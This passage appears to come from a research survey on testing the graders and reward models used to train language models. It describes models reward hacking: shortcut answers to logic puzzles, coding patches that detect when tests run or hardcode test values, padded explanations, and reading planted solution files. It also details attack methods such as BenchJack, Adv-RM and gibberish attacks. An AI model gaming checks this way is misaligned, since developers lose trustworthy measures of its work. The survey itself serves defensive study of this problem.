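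The tester also has to confirm that a change is harmless. Shihab and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of the altered solutions. The annotators judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, for example because a step used a quantity before it was defined, compared with 3.6% of the padding changes and 1.1% of the added confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but people reviewed only a sample, so some probably remain. A grader would be right to mark those down, which may explain part of the drop in correlation after reordering, but it wouldn't explain why a third of Math-Shepherd's scores went up.

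### Changing the task and keeping the answer

Some wrong answers pass every test case without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees several trains, is told which ones go east, and must write a rule that explains why. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train 0 goes east", which labels both trains correctly, so a grader that checks only the labels accepts it.

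Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, keeps the model's answer but renames the trains and cars in the puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train 0 fails because the renamed puzzle has no train 0. The test labels an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The original puzzle serves as a loose grader and the renamed one as a strict grader, which takes almost no extra work to build.

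On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 184 (74%). The original grader would have marked about 77% of the puzzles as solved. GPT-5 solved half and took a shortcut on one.

The choice of outputs also affected what the test could find. Eight models that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not been trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. Olmo 3 32B took none either, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had been trained for longer with such rewards, took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. A developer who tested the original grader only on outputs from those eight models would have seen no false positives of this kind. Adding a few handwritten lists of eastbound trains would have exposed the problem.

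Helff and colleagues confirmed that the grader was responsible by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and changing only the grader. With the original grader, rewards on the original and renamed puzzles began to differ after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming grader, there was almost no gap.

All of this evidence comes from one family of logic puzzles. Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that identified each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths would still pass after renaming, even though it too would just list the examples. The developer could catch such a rule by testing it on new trains that follow the same pattern.

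### Gaia2's tests of its own grader

Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its grader compares the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a correct sequence that a person wrote. It requires an exact match for details like which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this grader on altered versions of the correct sequences, some still valid and others not. By the benchmark's rules, a sequence with two independent actions swapped should pass, while one that replies to the wrong email should fail. A grader that accepted everything or rejected everything would therefore fail some of the tests.

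Froger and colleagues point out that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors", and that a correct sequence that has been altered may not resemble anything an agent would do. So they had people label 450 real agent runs and compared the grader's verdicts with those labels. The grader agreed with people on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A language model given all the actions and criteria at once agreed with people on only 72%, and barely half of the runs it accepted were successes.

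Training still exposed a flaw in an early version of the grader. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, an agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated code. The language model that judged the text accepted the message even though it contained no useful information. Froger and colleagues added a check on message style, which stopped the exploit in their later experiments. Tests made by slightly altering correct messages would hardly have included anything like that code, and labelling real runs helps only if the exploit is already common enough to appear among them.

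### Testing the order of the scores

Methods such as GRPO train a model on how each answer scores relative to others in the same group. If a grader scores every answer 0.3 too low, training is unaffected because subtracting the group's average removes the error. But even a nearly accurate grader can score a worse answer highest if its errors differ between answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures these problems separately. Let $V$ be an output's true score and $U$ its score from the grader. *Selection error* is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two outputs whose true scores differ, counting a tie in $U$ as half an error. The *signed gap* is the average of $U - V$. The grader is optimistic if the gap is positive, meaning it overrates outputs on average, and pessimistic if the gap is negative.

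Here are five invented answers to a customer's question, with scores from two graders:

| Answer | True score | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete and concise | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B: concise, one detail missing | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C: correct but padded | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| D: padded, two details missing | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| E: wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Grader P's errors are −0.05, −0.05, +0.15, +0.15 and 0, so their average size is 0.08 and the signed gap is +0.04. Grader Q's errors are −0.30 four times and −0.10 once, so their average size is 0.26 and the signed gap is −0.26. By either measure, P looks far more accurate.

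Five answers make ten pairs. P scores C above A, C above B and D above B, which are three mistakes, and gives A and D the same score, which counts as half a mistake. Its selection error is 3.5 out of 10, or 35%. Q orders all ten pairs correctly, so its selection error is zero. A product that showed users the highest-scoring answer would show the padded answer, C, if it used P and the best answer, A, if it used Q.

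The result depends heavily on which answers the developer includes. Without the obviously wrong answer E, six pairs remain and P makes the same 3.5 mistakes, so its selection error rises to 58%, worse than guessing at random. A test set with many obviously wrong answers can make a poor grader look good. The developer should choose answers about as similar in quality as those the policy will produce for the same prompt.

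For graders that only accept or reject, selection error follows from the two error rates. Let $a$ be the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate, and pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The grader puts them in the wrong order if it rejects the correct one and accepts the other, which has probability $ab$. It ties them if it accepts both or rejects both. The selection error is therefore

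$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

A grader that rejects everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its selection error is 50%. AceMath's false positive rate of 2.0% and false negative rate of 39.2% give 21%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a language model judge with rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, which give 25%. The two studies used different test sets, so the comparison is rough, but AceMath's advantage in selection error is much smaller than its advantage in false positive rate.

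Arunkumar and colleagues could measure selection error exactly because they chose a task with a computable true score. In this task, a model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features settled the decision. The true score is high if the explanation cites those features and few others. Before training any model, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests and scored them with deliberately faulty graders, four of which are below.

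| Fault in the grader | Average size of error | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.629 | 50.4% |
| Gives credit for relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones | 0.090 | 13.2% |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.076 | 4.8% |
| Uses an old set of access rules with one rule missing | 0.057 | 4.2% |

The second and third graders have similar average errors, but the second misranks nearly three times as many pairs because it doesn't penalise padding. The old rules give the wrong decision for 10% of all possible requests, but the selection error is only 4.2%, so a ranking test alone would make that fault look minor. Comparing the old rules with the current ones would reveal it at once.

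The signed gap can change direction depending on the outputs. One language model judge scored a set of prepared explanations 0.067 too low on average, but gave the starting policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731. A developer should therefore calculate and record the gap on both prepared examples and outputs from the model that is about to train. In these experiments, both numbers helped predict which faulty graders would do damage in training.

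Most developers don't have a program that computes the true score, but they can still estimate selection error by asking experts which of two answers is better. The signed gap is harder to estimate because it requires true scores on the same scale as the grader's.

### Choosing between the tests

| Test | Main cost | Source of the right verdict | Flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Writing mutations and a second grader | How each answer was made, and the stricter grader | Mistakes that no mutation imitates, or that both graders share when labels are missing |
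| Invariance | Making variants and checking that they are harmless | The claim that the change doesn't matter | Scores that are consistently wrong or always the same |
| Hand-labelled outputs | Experts' time | Experts' judgement | Rare exploits, and any that current models don't produce |
| Ranking | Finding answers of similar but distinguishable quality | An exact calculation or experts' comparisons | Errors that leave the order unchanged, and faults outside the sample |

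Fuzzing and invariance tests are an obvious place to start for a maths checker with a clear list of permitted answer forms, because a developer can run thousands of cases without asking anyone to judge them. A reward model for helpfulness has no strict counterpart to compare with, so the developer has to put more effort into expert comparisons and use invariance tests to check for suspected problems such as length bias.

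All four tests use outputs that exist before training, but a grader's error rates can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without an answer key that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. Testing on outputs from a more capable model than the one about to train can give some warning of such a change, but those outputs won't include everything the policy might discover while training for reward. A developer therefore also needs an attacker that adapts to the grader's responses.

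## Searching for exploits with an attacker

An attacker is a person or model that tries to get a high score for an output that doesn't do the task. It can study the grader, try something, look at the score and try again. The developer then has to check each high-scoring output, because it may be correct.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark had mostly found tests that reject correct fixes. Rajan looked for tests that accept wrong ones, and compared each patch (a proposed change to the code) with the reference fix, which is the change that the project's own developers made. Each attack went as follows:

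1. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, read the description of the problem, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with an instruction not to reproduce it.
2. It proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the confident ones through the benchmark's own grader.
3. A program compared each passing patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. If the two matched, the attacker had solved the task and the patch didn't count.
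4. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a patch as an exploit if its result differed from the reference fix's on any of them. (The script ran the reference fix twice and dropped any input whose result varied.)

Of the 127 patches, 25 passed, and these covered 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the attacker had only returned the reference fix. Of the other 20 passing patches, 18 behaved differently from the reference, which left exploits on 11 tasks, or 22.4% of all tasks. Without steps 3 and 4, the rate would have been 28.6%. Some exploits detected that a test was calling the code and behaved differently only then, while others handled only the exact values in the tests.

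Rajan then gave the same instructions to a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs. In three more runs, it didn't see the reference fix.

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference fix | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks with an exploit that differs on an input the description mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
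| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

When the attacker couldn't see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches reproduced it, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see which fix to avoid. It labelled one of the 28 a "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the right one. The attacker may also have memorised fixes from public code, and Rajan can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who counted every passing patch as an exploit would have blamed the tests for accepting correct patches.

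A patch can differ from the reference fix on an input that the description leaves open and still be a valid solution, which is why the table includes the last column. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches and labelled exploits on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), a rate between the two figures in the first row. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so none of these rates can be extended to the whole benchmark.

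One way to check the results is to see whether other models pass the hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the 28 hackable tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. However, these were nearly all the tasks that the attacker could pass at all, honestly or not, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between tasks that models can pass and tasks that they can't. After allowing for this and pooling three runs, Rajan still found a modest effect ($p = 0.014$). The first version of the audit, which lacked the comparison with the reference fix, had reported a gap of 14.1 points, with 123 of the 134 models showing a gap in the same direction. But three of its 14 flagged tasks were false alarms, and random sets of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time.

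### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what a grader would accept from someone trying to cheat. Rajan applied the same comparison to the training data of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B to find out what graders had accepted from an ordinary agent. The developers had kept each of the 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working through a task) in this data because its patch passed the tests, so the tests had acted as the reward.

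Rajan recovered 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. From the rest, Rajan took one per task in 12 software projects and obtained a result for 873:

| Finding | Trajectories | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the description mentions | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to a model's review | 60 | 6.9% |

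Rajan treats the 19.4% as an upper bound, since many differences are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 91 of the 169 cases harmless, for example because only the order or formatting of the output had changed, 18 unclear, and 60 wrong. A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% counting only those that both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. One wrong fix removed security checks from a login service. Another recognised the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers.

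All the reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled any case. The scripts may also have missed differences, so even the upper bound depends on the inputs they tried. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the description more closely than the reference fix did, which is a fault in the task. In a second public training set, R2E-Gym, the first review judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong.

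These rates are far below the 57.8% that Sonnet 5.5 achieved by trying to cheat. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, also shows a gap between the exploits that are possible and those that models actually use. Rajan's attacker found exploits on 9 of its 112 tasks, but a strict review confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from leading models. Further training could still make a rare shortcut common.

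### Attacking the whole evaluation

An attacker can also target the software that runs the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated attacker that directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps the evaluation code, noting every point where the code handles something the tested model can influence. It then looks for eight known classes of flaw, such as answers stored where the model can read them or a grader that shares an environment with the model. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it.

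Wang and colleagues allow only exploits that a model could carry out in a normal run. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to the model during the evaluation. Without these limits, it would show only that the person running the benchmark can cheat. Successes are easier to confirm than in Rajan's audit because the exploit doesn't attempt the tasks, so any task it passes is a false positive.

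BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tried, with near-perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader accepted test results from an environment that the submitted patch could alter, so a patch could change the reported results of nearly every task. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit, because one flaw that affects the entire benchmark can matter more than dozens that each affect a single task.

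A reported fault is also weaker evidence than a working exploit. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), an agent looked for faults in simulated laboratories and reported 39. On inspection, 13 were real, 11 were acceptable limits of a simulation and 15 were false alarms. None of the real faults affected the evidence used for scoring or a key decision.

Rubrics need a different kind of confirmation because there is usually no reference solution to compare with. The attacker in *RubricArmor* (2026) writes a response and names the defect in it. The attack succeeds only if the response meets every criterion in the rubric and a separate judge agrees that the defect is present and substantially lowers the response's quality. This rules out responses that are merely unusual, though the judge can make mistakes.

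### Training an attacker against a reward model

It is difficult to find responses that a reward model scores highly but that are bad, because an attacker that only maximises the score may write good answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Adv-RM, a method that searches for responses that the target model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.

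Let $R_1$ be the target's score for a response, $R_2$ the second model's score, and $T$ the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. Adv-RM trains an attacker by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T, \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, and both scores are in standard deviations. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21. A response that scores 3 and 1 earns −7, although the target scores it higher, because the second model also thinks it is good. (Both examples assume that the response is above the threshold.)

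After training, Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses that exceed the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They count an attack as successful if the target scores the response higher than an ordinary one but a judge rates it worse. The table compares Adv-RM with training a policy on the target three times longer than usual.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Longer training, human judges | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
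|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 82% |

The human figures come from about 50 samples per method. The first target gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to long responses with nonsense in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. The second row also shows how much a success rate depends on the reference. A developer who used Llama 405B as the judge would have rejected most of the attacks that people considered successful.

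To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an attack as the worse response and an ordinary response as the better one. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who compared only those scores would have missed the benefit. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

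Bukharin and colleagues use the disagreement between the models to infer that each attack in the added pairs is bad, and nobody checks the attacks individually. Some evidence for this inference comes from a simulated setting where they knew the true scores. The correlation between disagreement and true score was −0.70 among the attacks, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. The method will miss any response that both models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

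### Guiding one word at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the target's own scores to guide the writing, without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, looks for errors in both directions. To find a good response with a low score, it works as follows:

1. Start with a model that has learned to write the kind of response people prefer.
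2. At each step, take its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Ask the reward model to score the response so far with each of these added, and choose one that gives a low score, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent.
4. When the response is complete, keep it if it scores below the response that people rejected for the same prompt.

To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. The starting model is supposed to ensure that the response really is good or bad, and Pathmanathan and Huang used two language models to check this. REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than random changes or prompts that target chosen attributes. It had no such advantage for bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy would exploit. REFORM found more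 of these when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text was less readable.

Some of the errors are open to dispute. In one example, a misspelled and strangely capitalised refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while a response that explained how to carry one out scored 2.1. These scores are clearly wrong for a reward meant to prevent harm. But if the developer also wants readable answers, the refusal deserves a fairly low score, and the error is that the harmful response scored higher.

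REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model is already most confident, adds the errors it finds to the training data and trains a new reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang report that this improved robustness by 35–45% on average. They measured robustness by how much the reward model's accuracy dropped after changes such as padding, repetition and misspelling, so the percentage doesn't measure resistance to a new attack. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Continuing to train the old reward model on the errors alone reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, little better than guessing.

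### Attacks with gibberish

Both methods search among responses that a language model might plausibly write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its attacker writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces the tokens with others, producing a meaningless mixture of words, code and symbols. The reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise that score. The attacker needs no second model and no access to the reward model beyond its scores.

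The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. With two different replacement rules, 97.6% and 100% of the attacker's outputs scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. On a related reward model based on Qwen, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%. Anyone can see that the outputs are worthless, so no careful judge is needed.

The search was essential because random tokens never beat GPT-5's answers on the first reward model, and only about 1% of the attacker's outputs did before training. A developer who tested the reward model on random gibberish would have concluded that it handles gibberish well. Testing only part of a successful attack could also be misleading. With one replacement rule, outputs cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's 17.5, but the full 2,048-token outputs scored over 30.

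Ordinary training may not reach such outputs. The attack used no KL penalty, and its replacement rule made gibberish easy to produce, whereas a policy in ordinary training starts out writing sentences. The result matters most for a reward that will be heavily optimised or will score outputs from untrusted sources.

### How good was the search?

A failed attack is reassuring only if it would probably have succeeded against a flawed grader. According to *every benchmark is broken*, each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task received about three hours of human review, and the designers also prompted an agent to cheat on it. BenchJack still reached a near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench.

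Rajan found a similar gap on a benchmark of scientific tasks. An agent with up to an hour per task failed to exploit any of the 61 graders it finished attacking. But when Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, for example by rescaling the numbers or deleting values, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had attacked four of those five without success.

A developer can measure a search directly by planting flaws in a copy of the grader and counting how many the attacker finds. If the attacker finds 16 out of 20, its catch rate for flaws of that kind is about 80%, though with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The developer needs the catch rate to judge how much a failed attack should lower the estimated chance of a flaw.

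Hack-verifiable environments contain planted flaws and software that records when an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games and hid things in it such as the solution or a bug in the game's code. The 12 models tested used a planted flaw in an average of 17.2% of runs across four kinds of flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted solutions and tests in 89 programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks by default, in 15.9% when told to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to access solution or test files.

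These papers measure how often models cheat while doing a task, not how thoroughly an attacker can search. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't become worse at finding files when its instructions changed. To measure how thoroughly an attacker can search, a developer would have to tell it to find as many flaws as it can, without revealing how many there are. The closest comparison is from ordinary software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three models three attempts at each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found three bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

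Planted flaws are limited to the kinds that the person planting them knows about. Putting back real exploits that the developer has fixed is probably better than inventing flaws, but it still can't show how well the attacker would find unfamiliar kinds.

### Estimating what remains

Software inspectors have long used another method, capture–recapture, which needs no planted flaws. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that if several inspectors find mostly the same defects, few undiscovered ones are likely to remain, and if they find mostly different defects, there are probably many more.

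Suppose that two attackers search the same grader separately. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second attacker therefore found half of the first one's flaws. If it found half of *all* the flaws, its 10 must be half of the total, which makes about 20. In general, if the attackers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

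Together they found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

This formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, assumes that the attackers are independent, so that a flaw found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the other. That is usually false, because some flaws are easier for everyone. Here is a grader with 50 flaws that would produce almost the same counts on average:

| | Flaws | First attacker finds | Second attacker finds | Both find |
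|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 50 | 12 | 10 | 5.9 |

The estimate is still about 20, but 34 flaws remain instead of four. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for differences between bugs and between testers. These models can reduce the error, but they cannot detect flaws that none of the attackers can find.

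Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 show the problem. They found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 tasks, covering 35 different tasks, of which 29 appeared in at least two runs. Two runs therefore shared about 24 tasks on average, and the formula gives a total of about 34, one fewer than the three runs had already found. But Wang and colleagues' exploit, which targeted the software around the tests, worked on nearly every task in the benchmark. An attacker run repeatedly with the same instructions mostly misses the same exploits each time.

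Attackers that work very differently can cause the opposite error. If one reads the grader's code and the other corrupts correct answers, they may find few of the same flaws even when few remain undiscovered, and the estimate will be too high. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. A developer learns more from using different attackers than from the estimate, which is best treated as a reason to keep searching when it is high but not as a reason to stop when it is low.

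### What a hackability rate describes

The share of Rajan's 49 tasks with a known exploit was 22% with one attacker, 58% with a stronger one and 71% after three runs of the stronger one, although the tests stayed the same. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the grader and the attacker. Rajan recommends that anyone reporting such a rate name the attacker and repeat the runs.

The attacker's access should depend on the purpose of the test. If a developer wants to find as many flaws as possible, the attacker should get the tests and the reference fix. For estimating what a policy might find in training, the 32% from attacks without the reference fix is more relevant than the 58%. However, that attacker could still read the tests, and it had only three attempts per run, while a policy may have thousands.

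Comparisons between graders have the same problem. After Scale's engineers had repaired SWE-bench Pro, Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the new version with Sonnet 5.5 and found exploits on 23. The rate on SWE-bench Verified was 58%, but there the attacker had up to three attempts per task instead of two, and it could see the reference fix. On another 35 of the Pro tasks, the tests accepted patches whose correctness Rajan couldn't settle. To find out which benchmark has the better tests, someone would have to attack both in the same way.

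## Measuring what a flaw does during training

A policy may never use an exploit that an attacker has found, and it may find others that the attacker missed. To see what happens in training, the developer does a trial run, which involves training a small policy on the proxy, scoring its outputs with a reference kept out of training, and checking whether the proxy and reference scores diverge.

The reference is essential, because a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is learning the task or the grader's mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for graders that accept every correct response and some wrong ones. Compare two cases with the same grader: in one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution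 in both cases. An alarm that relies on this record alone will therefore go off just as often when nothing is wrong. (A developer who spots bad outputs by reading them is acting as a reference.)

Let $p$ be the share of responses that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of responses that are both accepted and correct is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 90% while $q$ rises from 50% to 70%, this share falls from 30% to 27%, but the reward curve shows only the rise in $p$. Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a task in which a model rewrites a string of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of a small model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers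 had planted the hint and shown the model wrong answers of this kind beforehand, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur.

### Setting up a trial run

The developer has to make several choices before training starts:

1. Train a second policy as a control, from the same starting model and on the same tasks, with the best reward available. The true score can rise even under a flawed reward, and only a control shows how much further it could have risen.
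2. Score both policies on tasks that neither has trained on.
3. Decide how large a gap would matter, and repeat the run with several random seeds.
4. Log what the policy does as well as how it scores, for example the length of its answers and the number of claims in them. Also count the training steps in which every response to a task got the same reward, since the policy learns nothing from those.

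The compute required varies widely. One run by Arunkumar and colleagues took about 75 minutes on a laptop, while each coding run in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) took about 64 GPU-hours.

### Seven faulty graders and an exact reference

Most trial runs have an imperfect reference. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task, explaining access decisions, in which a program can compute every true score.

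The program looks for the smallest sets of features that settle a decision whatever the other features are. Let $P$ be the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, and let $R$ be the largest share of any single set that the explanation cites. Apart from penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision, the true score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose an explanation cites eight features and three of them determine the decision. Then $P = 0.375$ and $R = 1$, so the score is 0.55.

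They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact score, and separately on each of seven faulty graders. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731 on sets of rules kept out of training.

| Grader | Fault | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (control) | None | 0% | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any features that settle the decision, however many there are | 20.9% | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
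| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 19.3% | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 45.3% | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19.2% | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as the same | 3.6% | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 6.6% | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
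| Language model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 9.0% | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Where the last column has two figures, each comes from a different random seed. As before, selection error is the chance of preferring the worse of two explanations, and a positive signed gap means the grader is optimistic. These values come from an audit on the training family of rules, so they differ somewhat from those from the earlier audit on a single set of rules.

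The runs had four kinds of outcome. Under the sufficiency grader, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run its proxy score on the held-out rules reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations had fewer words, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding. To check that the problem wasn't specific to one formula, Arunkumar and colleagues also trained on the recall-only grader. The policy again learned to pad, ending with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

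The policy learned almost nothing from the outcome-only grader. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the responses in the group got the same reward.

Noise weakened the training signal. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations. The true score ended at 0.821 with 5% noise, 0.678 and 0.648 with 15%, and 0.641 with 30%. In these runs, the noisy graders underrated the policy. The result also depended on the training software. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update, 15% noise reduced the true score to 0.083, although that figure comes from only eight test cases.

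The other three graders did little or no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected trouble from the language model judge because it overrated the starting policy, but its low selection error was a better predictor of the outcome.

They summarised the results in a formula. Let $s$ be the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps that taught the policy anything. Damage, meaning the control's final true score minus the policy's, was roughly

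$$1.81\,s\,u \quad\text{for optimistic graders, and}\quad 0.77\,s\,u \quad\text{for pessimistic ones.}$$

For the first sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ and $u = 0.547$, so the formula gives a damage of 0.21, compared with a measured 0.204. The audit behind these numbers was run after training, so the formula describes the original runs but did not predict them. It also underestimates the damage from the outcome-only grader by more than half.

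These runs also show why a control matters. The two sufficiency runs ended on average 0.078 below their starting point but 0.218 below the control. Nearly two thirds of the damage was missed improvement, which a developer would not have noticed without a control.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in different software and repeated it in eight configurations, with two base models. The sufficiency grader did some damage in all ten runs, and more than two standard errors of damage in seven. The policy cited more features every time. Recall-only training did more damage than sufficiency training where they ran both, and optimistic graders again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error.

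The size of the damage didn't replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. In tests, neither the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision nor the amount of training explained the difference. As predicted, a model that had barely been harmed lost 0.087 when given a better starting point, which suggests that a policy needs some skill at the task before it can exploit the grader. A trial run with too weak a model may therefore miss a flaw that a stronger one would exploit.

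A single seed can mislead too. In the replication, the outcome-only grader cost the policy 0.019 with one seed and 0.094 with another.

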